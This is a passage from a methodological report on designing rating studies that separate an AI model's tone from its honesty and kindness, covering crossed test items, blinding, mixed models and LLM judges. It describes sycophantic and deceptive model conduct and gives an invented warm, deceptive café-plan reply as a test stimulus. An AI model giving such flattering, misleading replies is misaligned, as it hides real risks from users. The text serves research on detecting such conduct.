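Another approach is to generate all the versions from the same content instead of rewriting an original. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) describes how a model can do this for research abstracts, writing them in the voices of different authors, such as a cautious one and a visionary one. For a rating study, researchers could list the assertions first, generate every version from that list, and then check each version against it.

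### 5. Randomise the versions and hide the model's identity

Each rater should see only one version of each situation, chosen at random. Someone who sees the warm and the plain version side by side will notice the difference and may guess the purpose of the study. The order of the replies should also be random. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the language models tended to favour the answer shown first, while the experts tended to favour the one shown second. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, add that an exceptionally good text can influence how a person judges the next one.

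Raters should not know which model or company produced a reply, because reputation can affect ratings of unrelated qualities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that adding a sentence saying a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted language models' assessments of it by 12 to 13 percentage points. The test didn't involve human raters, but the halo effect gives reason to expect something similar from them. Raters should all receive the same statement that an AI wrote the replies, because that label changes how people value sympathy.

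Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, used this kind of blinding in a study it funded itself. Its 490 evaluators wrote prompts on personal subjects, such as sensitive life advice, and saw replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The company randomised the labels for each of 850 conversations and asked evaluators to explain their ratings. The protocol is a good example of how to hide a model's identity, but it can't separate manner from character, because the two models wrote different replies and the same evaluator rated tone, sycophancy and truthfulness before choosing an overall winner.

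Raters may recognise a model even when its name is hidden. Chi and colleagues' raters correctly identified whether a reply came from the default, friend or therapist version 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Researchers can ask raters at the end which model they think they saw, and test whether those who guessed correctly gave different ratings.

### 6. Have different people rate manner and character

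One group should rate how coherent, warm and alive each text seems, and another should rate the model's honesty or kindness. Hosking and colleagues blocked people from joining more than one of their groups of raters. They also asked the raters who used a checklist of errors to give an overall score. For almost every type of error, those scores were more closely related to the errors than scores from people who hadn't seen the checklist. Similarly, someone who has just rated a reply's warmth may give warmth more weight when rating the model's honesty.

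The ratings of manner also show whether the versions differ as intended. If raters also find the warm versions more coherent, the study hasn't varied warmth and coherence independently. Hosking and colleagues had this problem because raters tended to find simply worded responses less assertive.

The study needs several people to rate the manner of each text, since people often disagree about it. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people applied a detailed checklist to 100 pairs of responses. They agreed fairly well overall (κ = 0.62), but only weakly on most questions of style.

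Researchers can also ask raters to explain their character ratings, then sort the reasons into those about conduct and those about manner. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) provides a codebook for a similar task. Two annotators read 98 pairs of explanations and noted which criteria each explanation used and which text each criterion favoured. The students Nisbett and Wilson studied were wrong about what had influenced them, so raters' reasons can suggest what they noticed but can't replace the comparison between versions.

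### 7. Add a behavioural measure of trust

A measure of trust should make participants depend on the model's honesty as well as its ability. For example, participants could read about a second café and earn £1 for correctly predicting whether it made a profit. The model recommends an answer, and participants know that its developer gains if they predict a profit. They can follow the recommendation or pay 20p for an independent report. The share who pay measures distrust.

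The recommendation should come from the behaviour recorded in the second step, so that trusting a deceptive model costs money. Otherwise the task would show that warmth makes people more trusting, but not whether it leads them to trust the wrong model.

### Crossed test items

If every honest reply in a study is also warm and fluent, a rater who notices only warmth will appear to judge honesty well. Crossed test items prevent this by pairing good conduct with an unappealing manner and bad conduct with an appealing one. Suppose the model has already told the user that the missing costs will probably sink the café, and the friend then asks what it thinks. A fluent, warm and deceptive reply might be: "You've put so much care into this plan. The figures are complete, and you can sign the lease with confidence." An awkward, cool and honest one might be: "Two costs not in plan, refrigeration and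 also the business rates. Lease should wait. Profit I do not see."

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, use the same logic to test language models as judges. For a given quality, such as whether a summary is consistent with its source, they divide texts into two groups. In one group, human ratings of that quality are close to the ratings of the text's other qualities, and in the other group they differ. They then measure how well the judge's scores match the human ratings in each group:

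CorrGap = |correlation in the first group − correlation in the second group|

If fluency influences a judge's consistency score, the judge will do worse on the texts whose qualities differ, so the gap will be large. On news summaries, three general-purpose judges had gaps of 0.12 to 0.22. A method that checks each small claim against the source had gaps of 0.05 to 0.06, which were not statistically significant. This suggests that judging one claim at a time reduces the influence of a general impression. However, Li and Chaturvedi treat human ratings as the truth, and those ratings may also have a halo effect.

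### An example with ratings

In an invented study, people rate the model's honesty from 1 to 7 after seeing what it told both the user and the friend.

| | Plain | Warm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Deceptive | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.9 | 5.1 | |

Honest conduct raises the average rating by 1.0 (5.0 − 4.0), and warmth raises it by 1.2 (5.1 − 3.9). More importantly, warmth raises the deceptive model's rating by 1.6 but the honest model's by only 0.8, so the gap between them shrinks from 1.4 in the plain versions to 0.6 in the warm ones.

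This loss of discrimination is worse than a uniform rise in scores. If warmth added 1.2 to every rating, the warm honest model would score 5.8 and the warm deceptive one 4.4, and people could tell them apart as well as before. Warm models would still have an unfair advantage over plain ones, but researchers could remove it by comparing models with the same tone or by subtracting 1.2, as style control does with votes. Neither method can restore a gap that warmth has narrowed. Stretching the scale would widen the gap but increase the random variation between raters by the same proportion.

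Warmth makes the honest model much harder to distinguish from the deceptive one. If individual ratings of each model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, a randomly chosen rating of the honest model would exceed one of the deceptive model about 75% of the time in the plain versions, but only 61% of the time in the warm ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 18 ratings of each plain model and 98 of each warm one. If all developers make their models warm, researchers will be able to make only the harder comparison.

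Warmth may not always make people judge bad conduct less harshly. In Cheng and colleagues' study, flattery gained less moral trust in the warm style, though the estimate was imprecise. Only a design that crosses manner with conduct can show which pattern holds for a given trait.

### Separate scales

One remedy is to ask about each quality on its own scale. In Wu and Aji's Multi-Elo system, judges compare answers separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each answer gets an Elo rating for each quality. GPT-4 had preferred a well-written answer with major errors to a correct one with bad grammar, but when it judged accuracy alone, the correct answer's Elo rating was much higher (1018 against 794).

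The scales were still not fully separate. GPT-4 judged each quality in a separate query, but for language it gave the well-written false answer 995 and the well-written correct answer 1415, even though neither had grammatical mistakes. "Language" included tone and coherence, so some of the difference may be fair, but the factual errors probably lowered the score too.

Separate scales did not significantly improve the crowd's judgements. Most people didn't seem to check the facts, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before answering. A scale for accuracy can't help people who haven't looked for errors, and a scale for honesty may not help people who have seen only one reply.

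Researchers who use separate scales should avoid merging them into one score afterwards. Garces Arias and colleagues point out that any average depends on weights that are hard to justify. Their method ranks one system above another only if it does at least as well under every scoring rule consistent with the scales, and better under at least one. If one system averages 6 for honesty and 4 for kindness and another averages 4 and 6, the method will usually leave them unranked.

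### Behavioural rubrics and choice of raters

With a behaviourally anchored rubric, raters check whether a reply contains specific conduct, such as agreeing with the user's judgement of another person, instead of judging whether it seems honest. Chi and colleagues developed one with nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the user, reframing the situation and endorsing the user's view of it. Raters mark whether each behaviour is present and, if it is, score its severity from 1 to 4. Endorsing the user's view isn't always a fault, since the user may be right, but it is close to what makes sycophancy harmful.

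Two trainee counsellors used the rubric, and 94 members of the US public used a version in plainer language. The table shows how well raters within each group agreed, and how often a majority of lay raters noticed behaviour that both trainees had marked.

| Behaviour | Agreement between trainees (κ) | Agreement between lay raters (ICC) | Cases the lay majority noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% |
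| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% |

The public missed 40% of the 30 cases of endorsement, even though the rubric described what to look for. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. The public also rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, although the friend endorsed more and reframed less. The rubric wasn't enough for people to spot endorsement reliably. It may still have helped, but Chi and colleagues didn't compare people with and without it.

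Averaging more raters can compensate for some disagreement. If r is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of an average of k raters is:

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

To reach a reliability of 0.8, a study would need about 10 lay raters per reply for soothing but 46 for endorsing. Adding raters reduces only random disagreement, so it would not correct an error that most raters share, such as mistaking warmth for honesty.

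Experts seem to notice faults better than the public does, but using them doesn't solve every problem. Wu and Aji chose their experts for their command of English, not their knowledge of the subjects, so the experts may have outperformed the crowd because they took greater care. Chi and colleagues' trainees agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Expertise in counselling may also do little to help someone judge honesty in a business plan.

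It is unclear whether training would make ordinary raters as good. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of raters could reduce the halo effect, but they didn't test this. A trial could randomly assign some raters to practise on crossed items and learn after each one how the model had really behaved. This kind of feedback worked best in the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, so it may help here too. The trial should measure the gap in ratings between honest and deceptive replies on new items, since raters might only have memorised the practice ones.

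### Warnings and longer interaction

Warning raters about a bias takes little effort, but there is little reason to expect it to work well. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge each type of error separately, yet the raters still marked down the factuality of irrelevant responses. Neither they nor Wu and Aji tested a warning about tone.

A warning could also appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose researchers tell raters in the invented study not to be swayed by warmth, and the raters simply take one point off every warm reply. The warm replies' ratings fall to 4.4 and 3.8, and warmth's average advantage drops from 1.2 to 0.2, but the gap between honest and deceptive replies is still 0.6. The warning would have succeeded only if that gap had widened.

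Longer interactions show raters more of an AI's conduct, but also more of its manner. Chi and colleagues studied only first replies, and Kim and colleagues' longer conversations had simulated users. Neither tested whether people judge character better after more contact. A test is hard to design because users respond differently to a warm model than to a cold one, so the conversations soon differ in content as well as manner. Researchers could keep the content fixed by showing people transcripts of different lengths, though reading someone else's conversation is less involving than having one.

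### The artificiality of matched text

Matched versions include combinations of manner and character that rarely occur. Current models seldom write clumsily, so raters may mark down an awkward but honest reply because it seems strange. A deceptive reply written by a researcher may also be easier or harder to detect than one written by a model.

A balanced study can also misrepresent how well people would judge real models, even if every text is realistic. In the invented study, half the deceptive replies are warm, and honest replies score 1.0 higher on average. If 90% of deceptive replies were warm in practice, but only half of honest ones, deceptive replies would average 4.64 and honest ones 5.0. The difference would fall to 0.36, even though raters judged each reply the same way as before.

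For this reason, researchers should also collect ratings of unedited replies from many models whose conduct they have measured, and check the ratings against that conduct.

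## What to adjust for when analysing the ratings

In unedited replies, manner and conduct vary together. An analyst can use regression to subtract the part of each rating associated with tone, as Arena does with length and formatting in its votes. Whether this measures character better depends on why tone and conduct vary together.

### Three roles for tone

Suppose honest conduct adds 1 point to a rating and a warm tone adds another. Model A is honest and writes 80% of its replies warmly, while Model B is deceptive and writes 30% warmly. A's average rating is 1 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 1 = 1.5 points higher than B's. Adjusting for warmth reduces the difference to 1 point.

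A friendly tone may accompany good conduct without being part of it. A's developer might have trained it to be honest and separately decided that it should sound friendly. Raters then give A an extra half point for its tone, which is unrelated to its honesty, and adjusting for tone correctly removes that half point. Analysts who call tone a confounder have this case in mind, although strictly the confounder is the developer's choices, which affect both conduct and tone.

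Tone may instead be one of the ways a disposition affects ratings. If A takes users' interests seriously, this may make it both truthful and gentle, and readers may notice the disposition partly through the gentleness. The full effect of the disposition on ratings is then 1.5 points. Adjusting for tone leaves only the direct effect of 1 point, which is the lead A would have if its disposition did not affect its tone. The indirect effect can be estimated by multiplying the disposition's effect on tone by tone's effect on ratings, here 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) uses this method to test whether features such as clichés explain the link between a text's AI-detection score and how much readers like it.

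Tone may also be part of the trait being rated. If speaking gently is part of being considerate, adjusting ratings of considerateness for tone removes some of what the study is meant to measure.

The ratings are identical in all three cases, so no regression on them can show which case is correct. Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

Even when adjustment is appropriate, the data must include enough variety. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) examines an automatic ranking that estimates how models would score if their answers were as long as a baseline model's, which is unreliable for a model that never writes answers of that length. Similarly, if every honest reply in a study is warm, the adjusted score for a plain honest reply is a guess. In an extreme example, *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer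 answer was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers had annotators judge the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but acknowledge that rewriting an answer to a set length can also change its quality.

### An admitted error and a grieving user

Suppose a model gives a user the wrong deadline for a tax return, and the user is fined and later asks whether the date was right. One reply says, "No, I gave you the wrong date." Another says the same and adds sympathy about the fine. Both replies admit the error fully and are equally honest, so a study of honesty should adjust for the sympathy. It should not adjust for a soothing phrase such as "a tiny mix-up" if the fine is large, because that phrase misleads the user about how serious the error was.

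Suppose a user whose father has died asks whether an earlier scan would have saved him, and the truthful answer is that it might have. One reply gives only the survival rates, while another gives the same rates gently and acknowledges the loss. The second reply is kinder, but adjusting for tone would make the two look equally kind.

Established measures of empathic communication treat tone in the same way. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and language models apply four such measures to 200 conversations in which one person supported another. One measure is whether a reply expresses warmth, compassion or concern, so subtracting warmth would remove part of the score. Another goes beyond tone and covers whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice, dismissed the other person's emotions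 or shifted the focus to themselves. The remark about unease in the café example could count against the model on that last point. The raters were also judging what people wrote, not their empathy as a trait.

### The case for adjusting

The best argument for adjusting is that ratings should not reward decoration, which developers can add without improving a model's conduct.

In Scale AI's votes, people preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. Adjusting for this delay is hard to object to because it is not part of the answer. Some models also lost votes because the connection Scale AI used to access them did not always return formatted text. Length had a large effect too. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

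*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that evaluators of clinical answers tended to prefer longer ones, and that the answers they preferred tended to be rated lower on safety-critical qualities. This is a good reason not to treat preference as a measure of safety. Adjusting for length may not fix the problem, since people may have preferred the less safe answers for other reasons.

### The case against adjusting

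Every reply has a tone. A truthful but tactless model may leave a bereaved person worse off, and a ranking that ignores tone would not reveal this risk. Tact also requires judging when sympathy is appropriate. A fixed deduction for warmth penalises sympathy for a grieving user as much as sympathy for someone converting miles to kilometres, although only the first is tactful.

Compar:IA is a French government website where people vote between models' answers. The paper describing it, *compar:IA* (2026), lists tone among the superficial cues that may influence careless voters, but also argues that many effects of presentation reflect how people judge rather than errors in recording their judgements. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of formatting and length in the same site's votes, explains that stronger models may organise their answers more clearly because the answers are better, in which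 case adjusting for presentation would remove useful information. The study's adjustment lowered the ratings of heavily formatted models almost exactly in line with their formatting (r = −0.98), but this only confirms that the calculation worked as designed. The researchers cannot tell how much of what it removed was bias and how much was quality.

### Reporting both results

Researchers should report results both with and without adjustment for manner. Before collecting ratings, they should define the trait, state which features of manner belong to it, and choose which result will be the main one. That would be the adjusted result for honesty about a factual error and the unadjusted result for kindness towards a grieving user.

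Developers could still advertise whichever result makes their model look best. Naming the main result in advance makes this easier to spot but can't prevent it. The recommendation also moves the argument from the statistics to the definition, but outsiders can debate a published definition more easily than a coefficient. For example, people could object if a company defined kindness as merely sounding sympathetic.

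A more serious objection is that both results may be wrong. *What Wins a Vote?* treats neither its raw nor its adjusted ranking as definitive, and the truth need not lie between them. If raters reward a feature that nobody measured, it may distort both results in the same direction.

The measure of tone may be faulty. Shi and colleagues compared sympathetic replies with short neutral ones and found that an automatic warmth score did not match people's judgements of empathy in most cases. An analyst who adjusted for that score would subtract something other than the warmth people perceived. Reporting the results with and without the adjustment shows how much the conclusion depends on it, but not whether either result is right.

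### Detecting a halo

Correlated ratings of separate traits can reflect real quality as well as a halo effect. Kumar and colleagues found very large overlaps even in experts' ratings. On a measure of empathy, relevance and fluency, the experts' scores on any two predicted more than 90% of the variation in the third. Some overlap is expected between items that mean nearly the same thing, such as feeling "understood" and feeling "seen" on another measure. Fluency and empathy are quite different, so their overlap is more suggestive of a halo effect.

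Factor analysis estimates a few underlying scores that could account for many correlations at once. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 12,000 judgements in which GPT-4o compared answers on five criteria. The first factor accounted for about 40% of the variation. A criterion's loading measures how closely it follows a factor. Correctness (0.81), completeness (0.84) and style (0.81) had almost equal loadings on this factor, while safety's was only 0.10. The factor could be a halo, or it could reflect answers that really were more correct, complete and well written.

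Differences between raters of the same reply are more informative. Suppose a reply's average ratings are 5 for warmth and 4 for honesty, but one rater gives it 7 and 6. If raters who find a reply unusually warm also tend to find it unusually honest, the reply's quality can't explain the pattern, because they all read the same text. The analyst first has to adjust for how generously each rater scores in general. This method misses any halo that all raters share equally, because it would affect the averages.

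In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 student essays in Portuguese for five skills. Each model's scores for the five skills had raw correlations with one another of 0.48 to 0.79. After accounting for the overall quality of each essay, the severity of each model and the difficulty of each skill, the average correlation was 0.26. Most of the raw correlation was therefore not evidence of a halo effect.

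Sunkavalli had planned to test whether the models showed more halo than trained people. An initial comparison suggested that they might, but the people had scored different essays for different traits, and the plan had not fully specified what would count as a pass. When the models scored the same essays for the same traits as the people, the models' correlations were lower. Their median was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the two people who scored each set had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47 on the first and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the figures depend heavily on the analysis. Analysing the same people's scores without the models' scores gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.26.

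Finding a general factor doesn't justify removing it. Suppose model A averages 6 for honesty, 6 for kindness and 5 for fairness, while model B averages 4, 4 and 3. Subtracting each model's own average leaves both with +0.33, +0.33 and −0.67. If A really behaves better in all three respects, the subtraction hides the most important difference between them. Before removing a general factor, researchers should check whether models that score higher on it also behave better in separate tests, which would indicate that at least some of it is real.

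### A mixed model for the ratings

When a study has varied conduct and manner separately, researchers can analyse all the ratings with one equation:

rating = b₀ + b₁ · conduct + b₂ · manner + b₃ · (conduct × manner) + rater + item + error

Here conduct is 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a deceptive one, and manner is 1 for a warm reply and 0 for a plain one. The rater term adjusts for people who give higher ratings than others, and the item term adjusts for situations, such as the café, that get higher ratings whatever the AI does. Statisticians call this a mixed model because it combines fixed effects (the b coefficients) with random effects (the rater and item terms), which are treated as draws from wider populations of raters and situations. A study of many AI models would also need a term for the model that wrote each reply.

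The invented study in the previous section, in which warmth made honest and deceptive replies harder to tell apart, gives these values:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 3.2 | Rating of a plain deceptive reply |
| b₁ | 1.4 | Gain from honesty when the reply is plain |
| b₂ | 1.6 | Gain from warmth when the reply is deceptive |
| b₃ | −0.8 | Change in the gain from honesty when the reply is warm |

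A warm honest reply scores 3.2 + 1.4 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 5.4. The interaction, b₃, matters most for judging character, because without it the equation would not show that the gap between the warm replies is narrower.

Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an average effect. If the standard deviation of ratings is again 1.5, about 18 ratings of each of the four kinds of reply would give an 80% chance of detecting the average effect of honesty. The same chance of detecting the interaction would require about 110 of each. A study designed to detect only the average effect could easily miss the interaction, so a non-significant interaction would be weak evidence that warmth does no harm.

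Researchers can also let the effect of manner vary from rater to rater. If warmth adds 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between raters, it barely affects some people and adds more than 2 points for others. Researchers can then identify which raters judge conduct similarly whether a reply is warm or plain.

Published studies have used parts of this equation. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) modelled empathy ratings from 500 people, with a fixed effect for who or what wrote each reply and random effects for raters and replies. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) tested whether the effect of varied citations depended on an answer's length, and found a significant interaction in only one of ten analyses. Both features describe the answer, so this didn't test conduct against manner. The paper also stresses that its results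 are correlations, and the full equation would have the same limitation if researchers applied it to unedited replies.

### Language models as judges

Feuer and colleagues studied what model judges reward using Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. They had the judge score five criteria separately and give an overall verdict. Across four judges, the average correlation between a model's overall score and its style score was 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. A general impression could have raised both the overall and style scores, so this doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts.

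The researchers then altered one model's answers and measured how far its score fell.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much more concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% |

The factual change affected only one statement in a long answer, for example by recommending inconsistent data formats instead of consistent ones, while the sarcasm ran through the whole text. Rudeness is also a real fault in an assistant. The experiment shows that a serious error can have very little effect on an answer's score, but for these reasons it doesn't show that the judge weights manners seven times as heavily as truth. Feuer and colleagues used judges from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may detect more errors.

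People and model judges also respond differently to some features. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six model judges with people on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. People gave more credit than the models did for length and for creative, engaging answers, and less for bold text. On a second dataset, people gave more credit for positive sentiment by one measure and less by others, so the evidence on tone is mixed. The six judges' biases overlapped considerably, so averaging their ratings would not remove them. These results are also associations found in unaltered answers.

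Maia Polo and colleagues point out that if a feature raises the scores given by both people and models, removing its influence from only the models' scores may make them agree less with people's. That matters if the goal is to predict human ratings, but a bias that people and models share still distorts the results if the goal is to measure honesty.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, studied something closer to judgements of character. In that study, 151 people and three recent model judges rated how 25 models behaved in many situations. The traits included caution and deference, but not honesty or kindness. The correlation between people's ratings and the model judges' ratings averaged 0.51, ranging from 0.63 for caution to 0.25 for deference, and the deference result was too uncertain to rule out no agreement.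 The model judges' verbosity ratings followed word count much more closely than people's did (r = 0.87 against 0.44).

Contreras also asked the 25 models to describe themselves. On a trait that covers adapting to and engaging with the user, their self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that models may share an idea of good behaviour that people don't share. The self-descriptions still correlated with the judges' ratings after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

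Agreement between judges is poor evidence that their ratings are right. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), two model judges ranked companion chatbots almost identically (Kendall's W = 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement), while four people agreed only moderately (0.58). The model judges may have agreed more because they were more careful or because they shared the same biases.

Model judges seem most useful when the answer is visible in the text. Kumar and colleagues found that models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (median weighted kappa of 0.60 and 0.58), and were more reliable than crowdworkers. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) but poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experience (0.29). Shi and colleagues found that model judges matched people almost perfectly when one reply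 was sympathetic and the other short and neutral, but those replies also differed greatly in length. Model judges do worse on harder material, such as conversations between several people. Samanta, Shohan and colleagues report in *LLM-as-a-Judge Fails to Evaluate Multi-Party Social Dialogue* that judges including GPT-5.2 agreed with people little better than chance on these conversations (kappa of about 0.11 to 0.17).

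Researchers who use model judges can reduce some of these problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its judges assess one criterion at a time to avoid a halo effect. Sunkavalli tested this on six of the cheaper models and found that it roughly halved the median correlation attributed to halo, from 0.31 to 0.16.

Researchers also need to check how harshly a judge scores. Sunkavalli's 12 judges correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their average scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Updating one model lowered its average score by 133 points. Having a judge score the same text repeatedly doesn't correct such differences. A study of character should therefore use one version of the judge throughout and test it on replies from models whose conduct is already known, including honest replies with an unappealing tone.
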